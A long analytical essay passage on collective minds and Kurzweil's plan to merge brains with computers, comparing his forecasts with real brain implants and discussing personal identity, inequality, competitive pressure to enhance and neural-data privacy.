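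Vinge was nevertheless optimistic. He thought broad, good-natured groups might be the best defence against people who like to wreck things, and he found Wikipedia's survival encouraging. He predicted that computer support would make the public the most powerful intellectual force of 2013 to 2019, but those years are better known for the growth of a few large platforms. His main fear was a nationalistic group mind, perhaps behind a virtual border that a government had encouraged. Such a mind might carry the government's policies further than the government intended.

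Heylighen describes a mechanism that helps explain the platforms' growth. When people choose between similar options, they tend to pick the one they come across most often, which makes it even more common, until it drives out the others. He uses this to argue that the world will settle on common standards rather than split into rival networks. But a company can own the winning option, as Google does in web search, where Schneider puts its share at about 92%.

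Heylighen also expects mutual dependence to restrain powerful organisations, but dependence is rarely equal. A small shop that disappears from search results may lose most of its customers, while the search company would hardly notice losing the shop. He wants governments to keep regulating markets, and points out that voters can replace a government but not the global market. A global brain would need a similar outside check, but no elected government covers the whole world.

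### Whether members can leave

Heylighen sees no reason why a superorganism should not tolerate hermits and small communes, provided they harm nobody. He expects few people to drop out, because society provides security, medicine and company. He also denies that dropouts would gain freedom, since they would spend most of their time finding food and shelter.

This last point is true, but it weakens his case that membership would be voluntary. If leaving means poverty, the fact that people stay is weak evidence that they like the arrangement. A milder version of the problem already exists. Schneider observes that an employee whose office edits its documents on Google's service cannot refuse to use it and still do the job.

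Leaving a collective mind becomes harder as more people join, because fewer remain outside to trade and work with. If 99% of humanity belonged to a global brain, the other 1% would still number more than 80 million, about the population of Germany. They could run hospitals and factories if they lived together, but probably not if they were scattered across the world and every supplier was inside the network.

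Law can make leaving easier. The European Union requires the largest messaging services to exchange messages with rivals that ask, so people can switch without losing touch with their friends. Similar rules could let former members of a collective mind keep their records and continue to trade with it. But such rules could not restore skills that people had stopped practising, and someone who had left much of their memory in the network might return to ordinary life badly impaired. The freedom to withdraw that Danaher and Petersen want would therefore require permission to leave, help for those who do, and a working society for them to join.

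### Many minds instead of one

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, propose a future in which people, machines and groups follow many different worldviews and none absorbs the rest. They define a worldview as the beliefs, values and ways of acting of a person or group. Groups could borrow parts of one another's worldviews. People would join "virtual states" based on shared views rather than territory, often several at once, and could leave easily. They would also choose which projects to support, so those who wanted a mission to Mars would pay for it.

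The argument for this variety comes from evolution. A failed species does little harm to life as a whole, while a successful one passes its adaptations on to many descendants. Veitas and Weinbaum want society to work similarly, with failures that stay local and successes that others copy. In a single tightly connected system, a fault in one part can spread everywhere before anyone understands it. This is a better argument for diversity than Heylighen's example of wandering ants, because it also gives a reason to keep whole groups independent of one another.

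The proposal has practical gaps, though. It makes leaving easy by assuming abundance, in which nobody has to compete for the means to live. It also needs a common platform to connect all the groups and maintain that abundance, and whoever ran the platform would have the power that the scheme is meant to spread out. Veitas and Weinbaum want to dissolve such centres of power, partly through technologies such as Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central bank, but a few large pools of computers now process most Bitcoin transactions.

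A world of views could include hiveminds. Veitas and Weinbaum expect that some people may merge into collectives with many bodies, and Danaher and Petersen would count even two merged people as a hivemind society. People who disliked a hivemind could live elsewhere. But a million people with a single plan might outbid or outfight a million who disagree. Stopping them would take something like competition law and a government able to enforce it. Veitas and Weinbaum reject hierarchical government, and their common rules would only coordinate the groups, without setting aims such as protecting the weak from the powerful.

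## Large-scale cyborgisation: how brains would be joined to computers

Kurzweil expects people to expand their own minds, rather than become parts of a collective one, by connecting their brains to computers that do more and more of the thinking. He has described much the same route for over twenty years. Brain implants have now reached clinical trials, so we can compare it with real devices.

### From the pocket to the cloud

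Kurzweil thinks the merger began with devices that people carry. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he calls them "brain extenders" and argues that anyone measuring human intelligence should count them as part of the person. The next step is to wear such devices, and TWiT's *Beyond AGI* quotes his view that virtual reality will replace the separate device before the technology moves inside the brain.

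Some people already have electronics in their brains, such as the electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease. But Kurzweil has long preferred a method without surgery that uses nanobots, robots small enough to travel through capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels. In 2003 he called nanobots "a significant improvement" over surgical implants, according to Subsense (2026), a company he now advises. In his plan, billions of them would enter the brain, detect and trigger the firing of nearby neurons, and communicate wirelessly with one another and with outside computers. They could link neurons that have no natural connection and suppress existing connections.

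The final step concerns the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles language, planning and abstract thought. Kurzweil thinks it works as a hierarchy, in which low levels detect simple things such as the edges of a letter and high levels recognise abstract ones such as irony. Nanobots would connect the top levels to simulated neurons in the cloud, which would act as extra layers for still more abstract ideas. Kurzweil expects this to happen in the 2030s and to give the nonbiological part of a mind thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. In Future Nexus' *Overheard At HumanX 2026* (2026), he predicts that AI will be inside people's brains by the early 2030s, and that people will be unable to tell its ideas from their own.

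These dates have barely moved since 2005, but a forecast that supported them has failed. Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduces a 2006 article in which Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before human-level AI. The order mattered because nanobots were supposed to scan brains from the inside and reveal the methods that AI would copy. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who replied in the same magazine, predicted, correctly so far, that AI would arrive well before nanotechnology could scan individual neurons.

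Kurzweil's timetable now depends on advanced AI coming first and solving the remaining design problems of nanotechnology. He mentioned this possibility in 2006 but thought the opposite order more likely. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, engineers would have only a few years to design the nanobots, test them in people and get them approved for healthy users.

### A thousandfold, a millionfold or a billionfold

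Kurzweil's estimates of the gain by 2045 differ by a factor of a million:

| Where the estimate appears | Gain | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 questions and answers | A billion | Machine intelligence created in 2045, compared with all human intelligence in 2005 |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | A billion | People's "effective intelligence" |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | Many millions | The extension of each mind |
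| A 2025 lecture at MIT | A million | Human intelligence after the merger |
| A summary of a recent interview | A thousand | Human intelligence after the merger |

The two billionfold figures are compatible. If the machine intelligence that Kurzweil described in 2005 were shared equally among everyone, each person would get roughly a billion brains' worth, much as he says in the passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The thousandfold figure comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, which looks like a machine-written summary and may be wrong. Kurzweil now usually says a million, as he did in the lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

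Hardware prices make the lower figures more plausible. If a brain performs 10^14 operations per second, as Kurzweil assumed in 2024, and chips keep improving by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, computing power equal to a thousand brains would cost about $300 at the start of 2045. The equivalent of a million brains would cost about $300,000, and that of a billion brains about $300 million. For capacity to grow from thousands in the 2030s to millions in 2045, as Kurzweil expects, it would have to double roughly every year, but at 49% a year it would grow only about 54-fold in a decade.

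Walsh's objection to de Garis, that speed is not intelligence, applies to these figures too. How much a person gained would depend on what the extra capacity did and how well the brain could use it.

### What implants can do in late 2026

The leading implants differ a good deal in how deeply they enter the brain and how many electrodes they use:

| Developer | Position of the electrodes | Electrodes | Experience in people |
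|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | On threads inside the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 people since January 2024 |
| Synchron | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 | 10 people by 2025 |
| Paradromics | Inside the cortex | 421 | US permission in 2025 for a speech trial |
| NEO, from Tsinghua University in Beijing | On the membrane around the brain | 8 | First patient in 2023 |
| University of California, Davis | Inside the cortex | 256 | Speech implant in a man with ALS in 2023 |

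Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a blood vessel, but the signal is weaker and less detailed. In its US trial, six people used the device for a year without a serious device-related injury to the brain or its blood vessels. NEO's first patient, who had a spinal injury, used the implant to close an air-powered glove around objects. In 2025 another Chinese team, in Shanghai, put flexible electrodes into the brain of a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games on a computer.

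Neuralink has the largest programme, though its implant is still experimental. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) counted 21 participants in January. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reported that by November there were more than 30, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind regulators rely on to decide whether a device can be sold. Neuralink describes the trial as the first of its kind in the United States for an implantable brain-computer interface. It may accept people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

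To grow from 30 people to half of humanity by the start of 2045, the number of users would have to double about every eight months. Neuralink's total has recently been doubling about every year and a half. Early trials are small by design, so their growth is a poor guide to demand for a finished product. But each new Neuralink user needs brain surgery, which is a good reason for Kurzweil to want another method.

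An implant for healthy people would also have to last for decades, or be easy to replace. Most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, slipped out of place within weeks, though engineers restored his control of the cursor by changing the software. Older designs have lasted longer. By 2022 Nathan Copeland, a paralysed man in a University of Pittsburgh study, had lived with his electrodes for more than seven years. The man with the Davis speech implant used it at home for more than 4,800 hours over nearly two years.

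### Reading, writing and doing better than normal

Nearly all of these devices only read from the brain. A computer learns which patterns of activity accompany an attempt to move a hand or say a word, then carries out the movement or displays the word. Kurzweil's merger also requires writing to the brain, because ideas from the cloud have to reach the neocortex.

In simple cases, writing to the nervous system is an old technology. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses for the hearing nerve, and Copeland can feel touch when a computer stimulates the part of his brain that represents his hand. Vision is harder. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists trials for device control and speech as active and one for vision as upcoming, after a first implant in a blind cat.

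In all these cases, researchers know roughly where the signals should go, because the brain keeps orderly maps of pitch, skin and visual space. Nobody has a similar map for ideas such as "mortgage". An electrode also stimulates many cells at once, so electrodes in the visual cortex produce flashes of light instead of pictures. A cloud neocortex would have to find out how each person's brain represents ideas, and might have to learn this over years of use, as a child's brain learns from the world.

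Most implants restore a lost function, and restoring it to even half the normal level can transform a life. Healthy people would need something better than normal to justify surgery. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink trained an AI model on 50,000 hours of brain signals and that users can now move a cursor faster than healthy people. This is better than normal, but only in one narrow task. Healthy people can also type with ten fingers and talk, so a faster cursor would improve their lives much less.

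The closest that brain implants have come to improving thinking is an experiment that Robert Hampson and colleagues reported in 2018. They worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, to investigate their condition. The researchers recorded the activity that preceded successful recall, built a model of it for each person and then stimulated the hippocampus with the patterns the model predicted. Memory scores rose by about a third above each person's baseline. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a weakness rather than enhanced a healthy brain.

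### Ten bits a second

Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil sees phones as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Converting words into bits helps show how much a brain link could speed up that access.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of a text from what came before. At five letters a word, a speed in words per minute becomes bits per second when multiplied by 5 and divided by 60:

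| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with a Neuralink cursor, one observed reply | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Davis speech implant, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant at the University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
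| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

The first figure comes from TechYes, which describes a patient taking 77 seconds to type a 16-word answer. Faster systems are often less accurate or have smaller vocabularies. The Stanford system in Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The slower Davis system reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*. The San Francisco system was faster than both but had a vocabulary of only about a thousand words.

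The conversion leaves out tone of voice, which also carries meaning. Neurotech Reports describes a later Davis system that instantly turns brain activity into a voice as the person tries to speak. Neuralink also wants to reach conversational speed, but FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists its speech trial as an early feasibility study running until October 2028.

Even a perfect speech implant would only let its user communicate as fast as everyone else. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology argued in 2025 that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, at 120 words per minute, produces 10 bits per second. They also considered blindfolded Rubik's cube solving. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion memorises it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Estimates for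 some activities are higher, including the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues found for speech. But their method used only the previous syllable to predict the next one, and a listener who follows the whole conversation can predict much more.

Zheng and Meister applied this to Neuralink, whose founder, Elon Musk, wants people to merge with AI. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead. A faster connection will not help people much if they can't decide what to say any faster.

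A brain link would still save the seconds it takes to pick up a phone and type a question, but glasses with a microphone could save most of them too. The narrow channel between people and computers matters less as AI improves, because a ten-word request can now start hours of work by an AI agent. John Smart, a futurist who also replied to Kurzweil in 2006, thought that by the time people could substantially improve their bodies biologically, they would have more interesting and powerful technology outside them. External technology could overtake implants in the same way.

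### The traffic inside the brain

The best reply to Zheng and Meister is that Kurzweil wants to add to the neocortex rather than find a faster way to communicate with a computer, and the parts of a brain exchange far more than 10 bits per second.

The corpus callosum, the main link between the brain's two halves, shows what such a connection might need. It has roughly 200 million nerve fibres. If each carried one bit per second, together they would carry 200 million bits per second, 20 million times the information rate of human behaviour. The corpus callosum also seems to help make the two halves one mind. After surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, each half of a patient's brain could respond to things that the other had not seen.

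So a wide enough link might make a computer feel like part of its user, which no phone can do. But the corpus callosum has about 200,000 times as many fibres as Neuralink's implant has electrodes (1,024). Closing that gap would require the number of electrodes to double between 17 and 18 times. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate the gap would close in about 120 years. Neuralink plans to move much faster, and in 2025 it aimed for 25,000 electrodes per implant by 2028. If it met that target and kept up the pace, it would match the corpus callosum around 2040. That would be fairly close to Kurzweil's timetable, but surgeons would have to place hundreds of millions of electrodes without damaging the brain.

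A high-bandwidth link also might not remove the limit on behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, but the brain acts on only about ten. Nobody knows why the reduction is so large. One possibility is that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. If so, extra neocortex could give them better ideas, but they would still have to consider those ideas one by one.

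### Nanobots in the capillaries

Kurzweil proposes to avoid the surgery by making the devices tiny. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he cites a pea-sized implant for Parkinson's disease and expects the technology to be 100,000 times smaller in 25 years. His 2006 article gives the underlying rate, a reduction in volume of about 100-fold every decade. Shrinking a device's volume 100,000-fold makes it only 46 times narrower, so an implant 7 millimetres across would shrink to 0.15 millimetres, still about 20 times as wide as a red blood cell. At the same rate, the implant would take 45 years in total to become small enough to fit through a capillary.

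Real devices are moving in this direction. In 2025 researchers at Cornell University and their colleagues described a light-powered wireless sensor, about 0.3 millimetres long and 0.07 millimetres wide, that had recorded brain activity in mice for more than a year. It is still about ten times as wide as a red blood cell, and it cannot move by itself.

Kurzweil used to describe nanobots as the size of blood cells, but in recent years he has called them robots "the size of molecules", which would be much harder to build. A typical protein molecule is about 5 nanometres across, whereas a modern transistor and its connections take up about 50. A robot the size of a protein would have no room for even one transistor, let alone a computer and a transmitter.

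The most detailed proposal comes from a 2019 paper by Nuno Martins, Robert Freitas and colleagues. It describes microscopic robots that would travel through the bloodstream and cross the barrier that keeps most foreign substances out of the brain. Some would settle inside the brain's 86 billion neurons, others inside the supporting cells, and others beside each of roughly 200 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Together they would send up to 6 × 10^16 bits per second through optical fibres inside the body and on to a supercomputer. The fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres.

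That is about 40 times the combined capacity of all international internet links in 2024, for a single brain. Power is a worse problem. A very efficient optical link today uses about a picojoule (10^−12 joules) per bit. At that rate the robots would need 60 kilowatts for communication alone, 3,000 times the 20 watts the brain uses, and nearly all of it would become heat. Warming brain tissue by more than a degree or two can damage it.

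This objection is much weaker against a more modest link. At a picojoule per bit, a connection carrying as much data as the corpus callosum would need only a fifth of a milliwatt. Radio would use more, but probably not enough to cause dangerous heating. Kurzweil's plan does not require recording every synapse, so heat alone doesn't rule it out.

The body's defences may be harder to get past. Proteins stick to foreign particles within minutes of their entering the blood, and immune cells then recognise and swallow many of the particles. Scar tissue forms around ordinary electrodes and weakens their signals. Billions of robots as wide as capillaries could also block these vessels and cause many very small strokes.

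Richard Jones, a British physicist who works on soft materials, doubts that engineers could build such robots. Designs for nanobots often resemble ordinary machines made very small, with rigid gears and bearings. In warm water, molecules would constantly strike parts this small and make them shake, and the parts would stick to one another and to whatever touched them. Living cells do contain motors and pumps, but these are soft and flexible, and they use the random shaking to move. Jones concludes that nanotechnology that works inside the body will probably look more like biology. Such technology could still allow very sophisticated medicines, but it is a problem for Kurzweil, who wants electronics because biology is slow.

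Subsense, which Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, avoids some of these problems with much simpler particles. Users would inhale them through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would control them, so most of the machinery would stay outside the head. The company has raised $27 million and tested parts of the system on mice, but the cap it showed to reporters was a non-working mock-up. If the particles prove safe, they could read and stimulate the brain without surgery, but they would have to perform far better than any existing implant to connect a neocortex to the cloud.

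### A brain with a millionfold extension

If all this works and by 2045 the machine part of a person's mind has a million times the capacity of the brain, it could do as much thinking in one second as the brain does in eleven and a half days. The machine part would be an artilect on its own, so de Garis's Terrans would have good reason to treat the whole as an artilect too. Kurzweil's argument from descent does not refute this view, because artilects would also come from human work.

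A better answer is that the brain could remain in charge, since small parts often steer large ones. The hypothalamus, which weighs about 4 grams, helps control hunger, thirst and sleep, and so strongly influences what the other 99.7% of the brain does. A biological brain might likewise supply the desires while its extension worked out how to satisfy them. But the hypothalamus evolved with the rest of the brain and has powerful chemical and electrical connections to it. Engineers would have to give the brain similar power over a machine a million times its size, and keep the machine from weakening that power.

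Narrow and wide links would both cause problems. At ten bits per second, a person could choose among about a thousand options every second, but the machine part would have prepared all of them, and the person would have no time to check its work. This person would be more like the owner of an artilect than a cyborg, and would have to trust the machine for the same reasons an owner would. With a link as wide as the corpus callosum, the two parts would influence each other constantly, and the person might not know which part a new wish had come from. Kurzweil welcomes that as a sign that the merger has succeeded, but people who joined a hivemind would have the same difficulty telling whether a wish was their own.

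Kurzweil is inconsistent about who would be in control. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". If AI has become part of us by then, it is unclear who "we" refers to, unless he means the biological part of us.

A connection failure would be a practical test of whether the machine part was an extension of the person or an artilect. It was an extension if it stops and the brain carries on with its plans. If the machine part instead keeps working almost unaffected, it was already an artilect, regardless of which of the two is considered the original person. Engineers could design every extension to stop when it lost contact with its brain. But an extension that never had to wait for a brain would work faster, so anyone who wanted more speed would have a reason to remove that rule.

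## Identity, inequality and pressure to enhance in a cyborg society

A machine extension that kept running after the person's brain died would remember that person's life and claim to be them. Whether it was right would depend on what makes someone the same person over time. Kurzweil's answer is patternism, the view that a person is a continuing pattern of information and not the particular matter that carries it.

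### The copy and the replaced neurons

Kurzweil starts from the fact that bodies keep replacing their material. In his 2005 book, he notes that the proteins that power a synapse last about an hour and certain receptors about five days. He compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond.

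Kurzweil overstates how quickly neurons change when he says they replace all their molecules within a month. Researchers in Stockholm dated human neurons by the radioactive carbon that nuclear tests had left in their DNA, and found that those in the cortex are about as old as the person. The mistake barely weakens his argument, since hardly anyone thinks a person consists of a few long-lived molecules.

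In Kurzweil's first thought experiment, someone scans him while he sleeps and builds a copy with all his memories, good enough to pass a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test. In the morning he hears that the copying went well and that nobody needs his old body any more. He would object, because he is still there and might never have known about the copy. He concludes that the copy is someone else, and that destroying the original would be the end of him even if nobody could tell the difference.

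In the second, nanobots replace a small part of his brain with an electronic equivalent. He is still himself afterwards, as people with cochlear implants are. The nanobots replace another part, and then another, until nothing biological remains. Neither he nor any of his friends notices at any stage that someone has gone missing, so this time he seems to survive.

Yet both stories end with an electronic Ray and no biological one. If the first kills him, it is hard to see why the second does not. Kurzweil even wonders whether the ordinary replacement of his molecules means that someone very similar is constantly taking his place. He never settles the matter, saying only that he remains a patternist "despite these dilemmas". Edge's *What Is Your Question? ... Why?* (2002) contains an early version of the puzzle. Kurzweil (2020) chose it again in *celebrating*, for his book's fifteenth anniversary,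 and still did not resolve it.

The weak step is his claim that gradual replacement is "entirely equivalent" to copying someone and then destroying the original. The two processes have the same result but different histories, and history may be part of what makes someone the same person.

### What Parfit and Chalmers would say

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, explains that copies are a serious problem for a view like Kurzweil's because a person, unlike a pattern, apparently cannot exist in two places at once. Suppose a computer runs a copy of Dave's brain, DigiDave, while the biological original, BioDave, lives on. If both were Dave, they would be the same person, but they are already having different experiences.

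One solution is that Dave survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. That is BioDave while he lives, and DigiDave if BioDave is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what has happened to somebody else, which many people find hard to accept.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people should care about whether memory, character and intention continue, rather than about identity. He imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a brain into different bodies, where both halves go on working. The original person cannot be identical to two people, but it would be odd to call this death when everything worth caring about has continued in both successors. A patternist who adopted this view could stop worrying about which Ray is the real one. But the man who wakes to find he has been copied should then regard his own destruction as about as good as ordinary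 survival, which Kurzweil refuses to do.

Chalmers is more hopeful about gradual replacement. In his example, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Anyone who thinks Dave no longer exists at the end must say when he ceased to exist, and the steps could be as small as one neuron. People lose neurons as they age, so it is implausible that losing one could end a person's existence. Critics can reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave gradually ceases to exist. They can also accept that he survives gradual replacement but deny that he would survive being copied. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one remains the same ship because each stage develops from the previous one, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

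All this assumes that electronic parts can support consciousness. Philosophers who consider consciousness essentially biological deny this. Chalmers answers that if they were right, Dave's experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade, while Dave went on behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible. He is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain.

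Most philosophers are less optimistic. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 54% of the 1,016 who answered thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27% thought it would be survival. The question did not specify whether the replacement was gradual. In the same survey, 44% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 19% a biological one, so some philosophers who think psychology makes the person apparently doubt that an emulation would preserve that psychology.

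These arguments count more against some of Kurzweil's plans than others. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil described a regularly updated backup of the mind as a form of immortality, but his own first thought experiment implies that the restored person would be someone else. Adding hardware to a living brain is much less of a threat to identity, because the brain is still there. But if the machine part doubles every year, as he expects, after ten years everything the person started with makes up less than a thousandth of the mind. Chalmers thinks that people survive even a complete redesign if each stage is continuous with the one before. Adults have outgrown their four-year-old selves in much the same way, and nobody thinks the child died. Still, someone deciding whether to enhance herself might care less about surviving than about still loving the same people.

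### From costly to almost free

Kurzweil's standard answer to the fear that only the rich will be enhanced is that new information technology improves as its price falls. At first it works badly and only an elite can afford it. It then becomes merely expensive, later works well and is cheap, and finally works extremely well and costs almost nothing. In a mid-1990s film, taking out a mobile phone marked a character as rich or important, but a decade later mobile phones were common even in rural China. In 2005 he estimated that a technology took about ten years to spread from its first buyers to nearly everyone else, and he expected this delay to fall to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025.

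Kurzweil was right about prices but too optimistic about how quickly the technology would spread. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007, but only a little over half of the world's people owned a smartphone in 2023, according to the industry association GSMA.

Kurzweil's other example, AIDS drugs, fits the theory less well than he thinks. The annual cost of treatment fell from tens of thousands of dollars to about a hundred in poor countries, which he credits to drugs being "essentially an information technology". But much of the fall came after the Indian company Cipla offered generic versions for $350 a year in 2001, when patented treatment cost over $10,000. Competition and political pressure brought the price down, and Kurzweil acknowledges that millions of people had died because rich countries were slow to share the drugs.

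Cochlear implants are a better guide to the future price of brain implants than phones are. US regulators approved the first one in 1984, and four decades later the device, operation and follow-up in the United States still typically cost more than $30,000. The price of electronics falls much faster than the price of surgery. Suppose an implant costs $20,000 and the surgery and aftercare another $20,000. If the price of the device halves every two years and the other costs stay the same, the device costs $625 after ten years, but the patient still pays $20,625 in total.

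Kurzweil would avoid this cost with nanobots that people could swallow or inject, and later instruct to leave the body. If they worked, access might spread as it did with phones. The web page *Ray Kurzweil* reproduces a talk in which he calls technology a "leveler" because anyone can use the smartest systems for a small subscription. But the machine part of the mind would still need a connection, software updates and somebody's data centre. People who stopped paying for a cloud neocortex would lose part of their own thinking, rather than just a service, as with a phone.

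The length of the delay matters because early advantages compound. Suppose two people have equal savings, but one gets an implant first and uses it to earn 15% a year while the other earns 5%. If he catches up after three years, she is 31% richer. If it takes him ten years, she has about two and a half times his wealth, and she keeps that lead even though they now have identical implants. Kurzweil's case therefore depends on enhancement spreading faster than smartphones did. Late adopters would at least get better hardware, while the pioneers might need a second operation to replace theirs.

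### When the maker fails

More than 350 blind or nearly blind people received retinal implants from the company Second Sight. Its Argus II used a camera mounted on glasses, a processor worn on the body and 60 electrodes on the retina. It let users see patches of light and dark. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went bankrupt. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One man whose equipment broke had to find spares through other people, and another needed a brain scan but could not get the company's advice on whether the scan was safe with the implant.

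These people were left with dead or ageing hardware in their eyes, whereas Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had to give up a brain implant she wanted to keep. The device, which she received in a trial, warned her of coming seizures and gave her the confidence to live normally. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she and her husband had offered to buy it. She told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that it had become part of her.

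If Kurzweil is right that extensions belong to the person, her loss was more like an injury than the end of a product. Regulators could require makers to set aside money for long-term support, publish their technical specifications if they close, and let other firms maintain the devices. These rules would make implants more expensive and would be much harder to apply to a cloud service that no small firm could take over.

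### A race for one promotion

Some goods are valuable only because other people have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods, and compared pursuing them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd where everyone does the same and nobody sees any better. An enhancement can likewise stop being an advantage once everyone has it.

Suppose ten equally able colleagues compete for a promotion worth $100,000. A $4,000 implant makes its user twice as likely to win as any colleague without one.

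| Who has the implant | Your chance | Your expected gain, less any cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $10,000 |
| Only you | 18.2% | $14,182 |
| Everyone except you | 5.3% | $5,263 |
| Everyone | 10% | $6,000 |

Each of the ten is better off buying the implant whatever the others do, so all ten buy it. Each then has the same chance as at the start but is $4,000 poorer. All would be better off if they could agree not to buy, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

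The result changes if the implant is also useful in itself. If it prevents illness, and that benefit is worth $7,000 to each user, everyone ends up with $13,000, more than they had before anybody bought one. Other people can benefit too, as pedestrians would from an implant that stopped drivers falling asleep. Most improvements to thinking would probably combine an advantage over others with a real benefit. A quicker worker takes the promotion from a colleague but also gets more done, so a government would have trouble discouraging only the wasteful part.

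Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". That is true of someone who drops out alone, but it does not show that everyone gains by continuing, or that a joint agreement to stop would be suicidal. He thinks that only a worldwide totalitarian state could halt progress altogether, but people do sometimes limit a particular race. Sports organisations, for example, ban performance-enhancing drugs, and though athletes cheat, most events have not become open competitions in drug use.

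### When most people have adopted

In the example, an unenhanced worker's chance falls from 10% to 9.1% when one colleague gets an implant, and to 5.3% when nine do. Refusing an implant therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as more colleagues accept one, even though the worker who refuses has not changed.

When enhancement becomes common enough, it does more than intensify competition. While enhanced people are rare, schools, employers and public offices have to suit everyone else. Once enhanced people are the majority, it becomes cheaper to design for them. Some car parks and concert venues similarly now expect people to have smartphones. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that within a decade simple brain-computer interfaces will affect daily life much as smartphones do. A healthy person without a link to the cloud would in practice be disabled if courses, contracts and safety instructions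 were written for people who had one.

Literacy shows that this kind of change can be good. In a medieval village, someone who could not read was at little disadvantage, but today that person would struggle to hold most jobs. Few people regret this change, and governments make children learn to read. Unlike an implant, though, reading needs no surgery and no company can switch it off. The state also pays for the lessons.

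### Neural data and public opinion

Implants also give whoever runs them access to brain signals, a danger Kurzweil recognised early. He asked who would control the nanobots and warned that governments, extremists or hackers might use them to monitor and even control people's thoughts. Current laws deal mainly with monitoring.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used its headset. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws differ considerably in their details. Colorado's covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so it may not cover a company that studies customers' moods.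 A 2024 review by the Neurorights Foundation shows why such laws are needed. It found that 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies placed no meaningful limits on their own access to users' neural data.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns against employers using the technology to monitor productivity. It also calls on governments to protect freedom of thought, but it is not binding.

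Most US adults say they would not want an implant for enhancement. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults in late 2021, 20% said they would want a chip that let them process information much faster and more accurately, and 78% said they would not. While 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad. In a 2016 Pew survey that worded the question differently, 32% wanted such a chip. Medical uses were far more popular. In 2021, about three quarters favoured allowing implants that would help paralysed people move.

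Kurzweil thinks these answers mean little. He told Science Friday that twenty years ago people did not expect to use phones either, and PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes a similar reply, that very few people had phones in 2005. He presumably meant smartphones, since his book of that year treated mobile phones as already cheap and widespread. He is right that people are bad at predicting what they will buy, but the comparison with phones cannot show that they will be glad they bought it, because many people may have bought a phone partly because everyone else had one.

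### The right to remain unenhanced

The simplest argument for a right to refuse enhancement is that people should decide what enters their own bodies. Uncertainty about identity strengthens this argument. If experts cannot agree whether replacing a brain would kill its owner, nobody should have to take that risk to keep a job. People can support this right without sharing the Terrans' hostility to Cyborgs.

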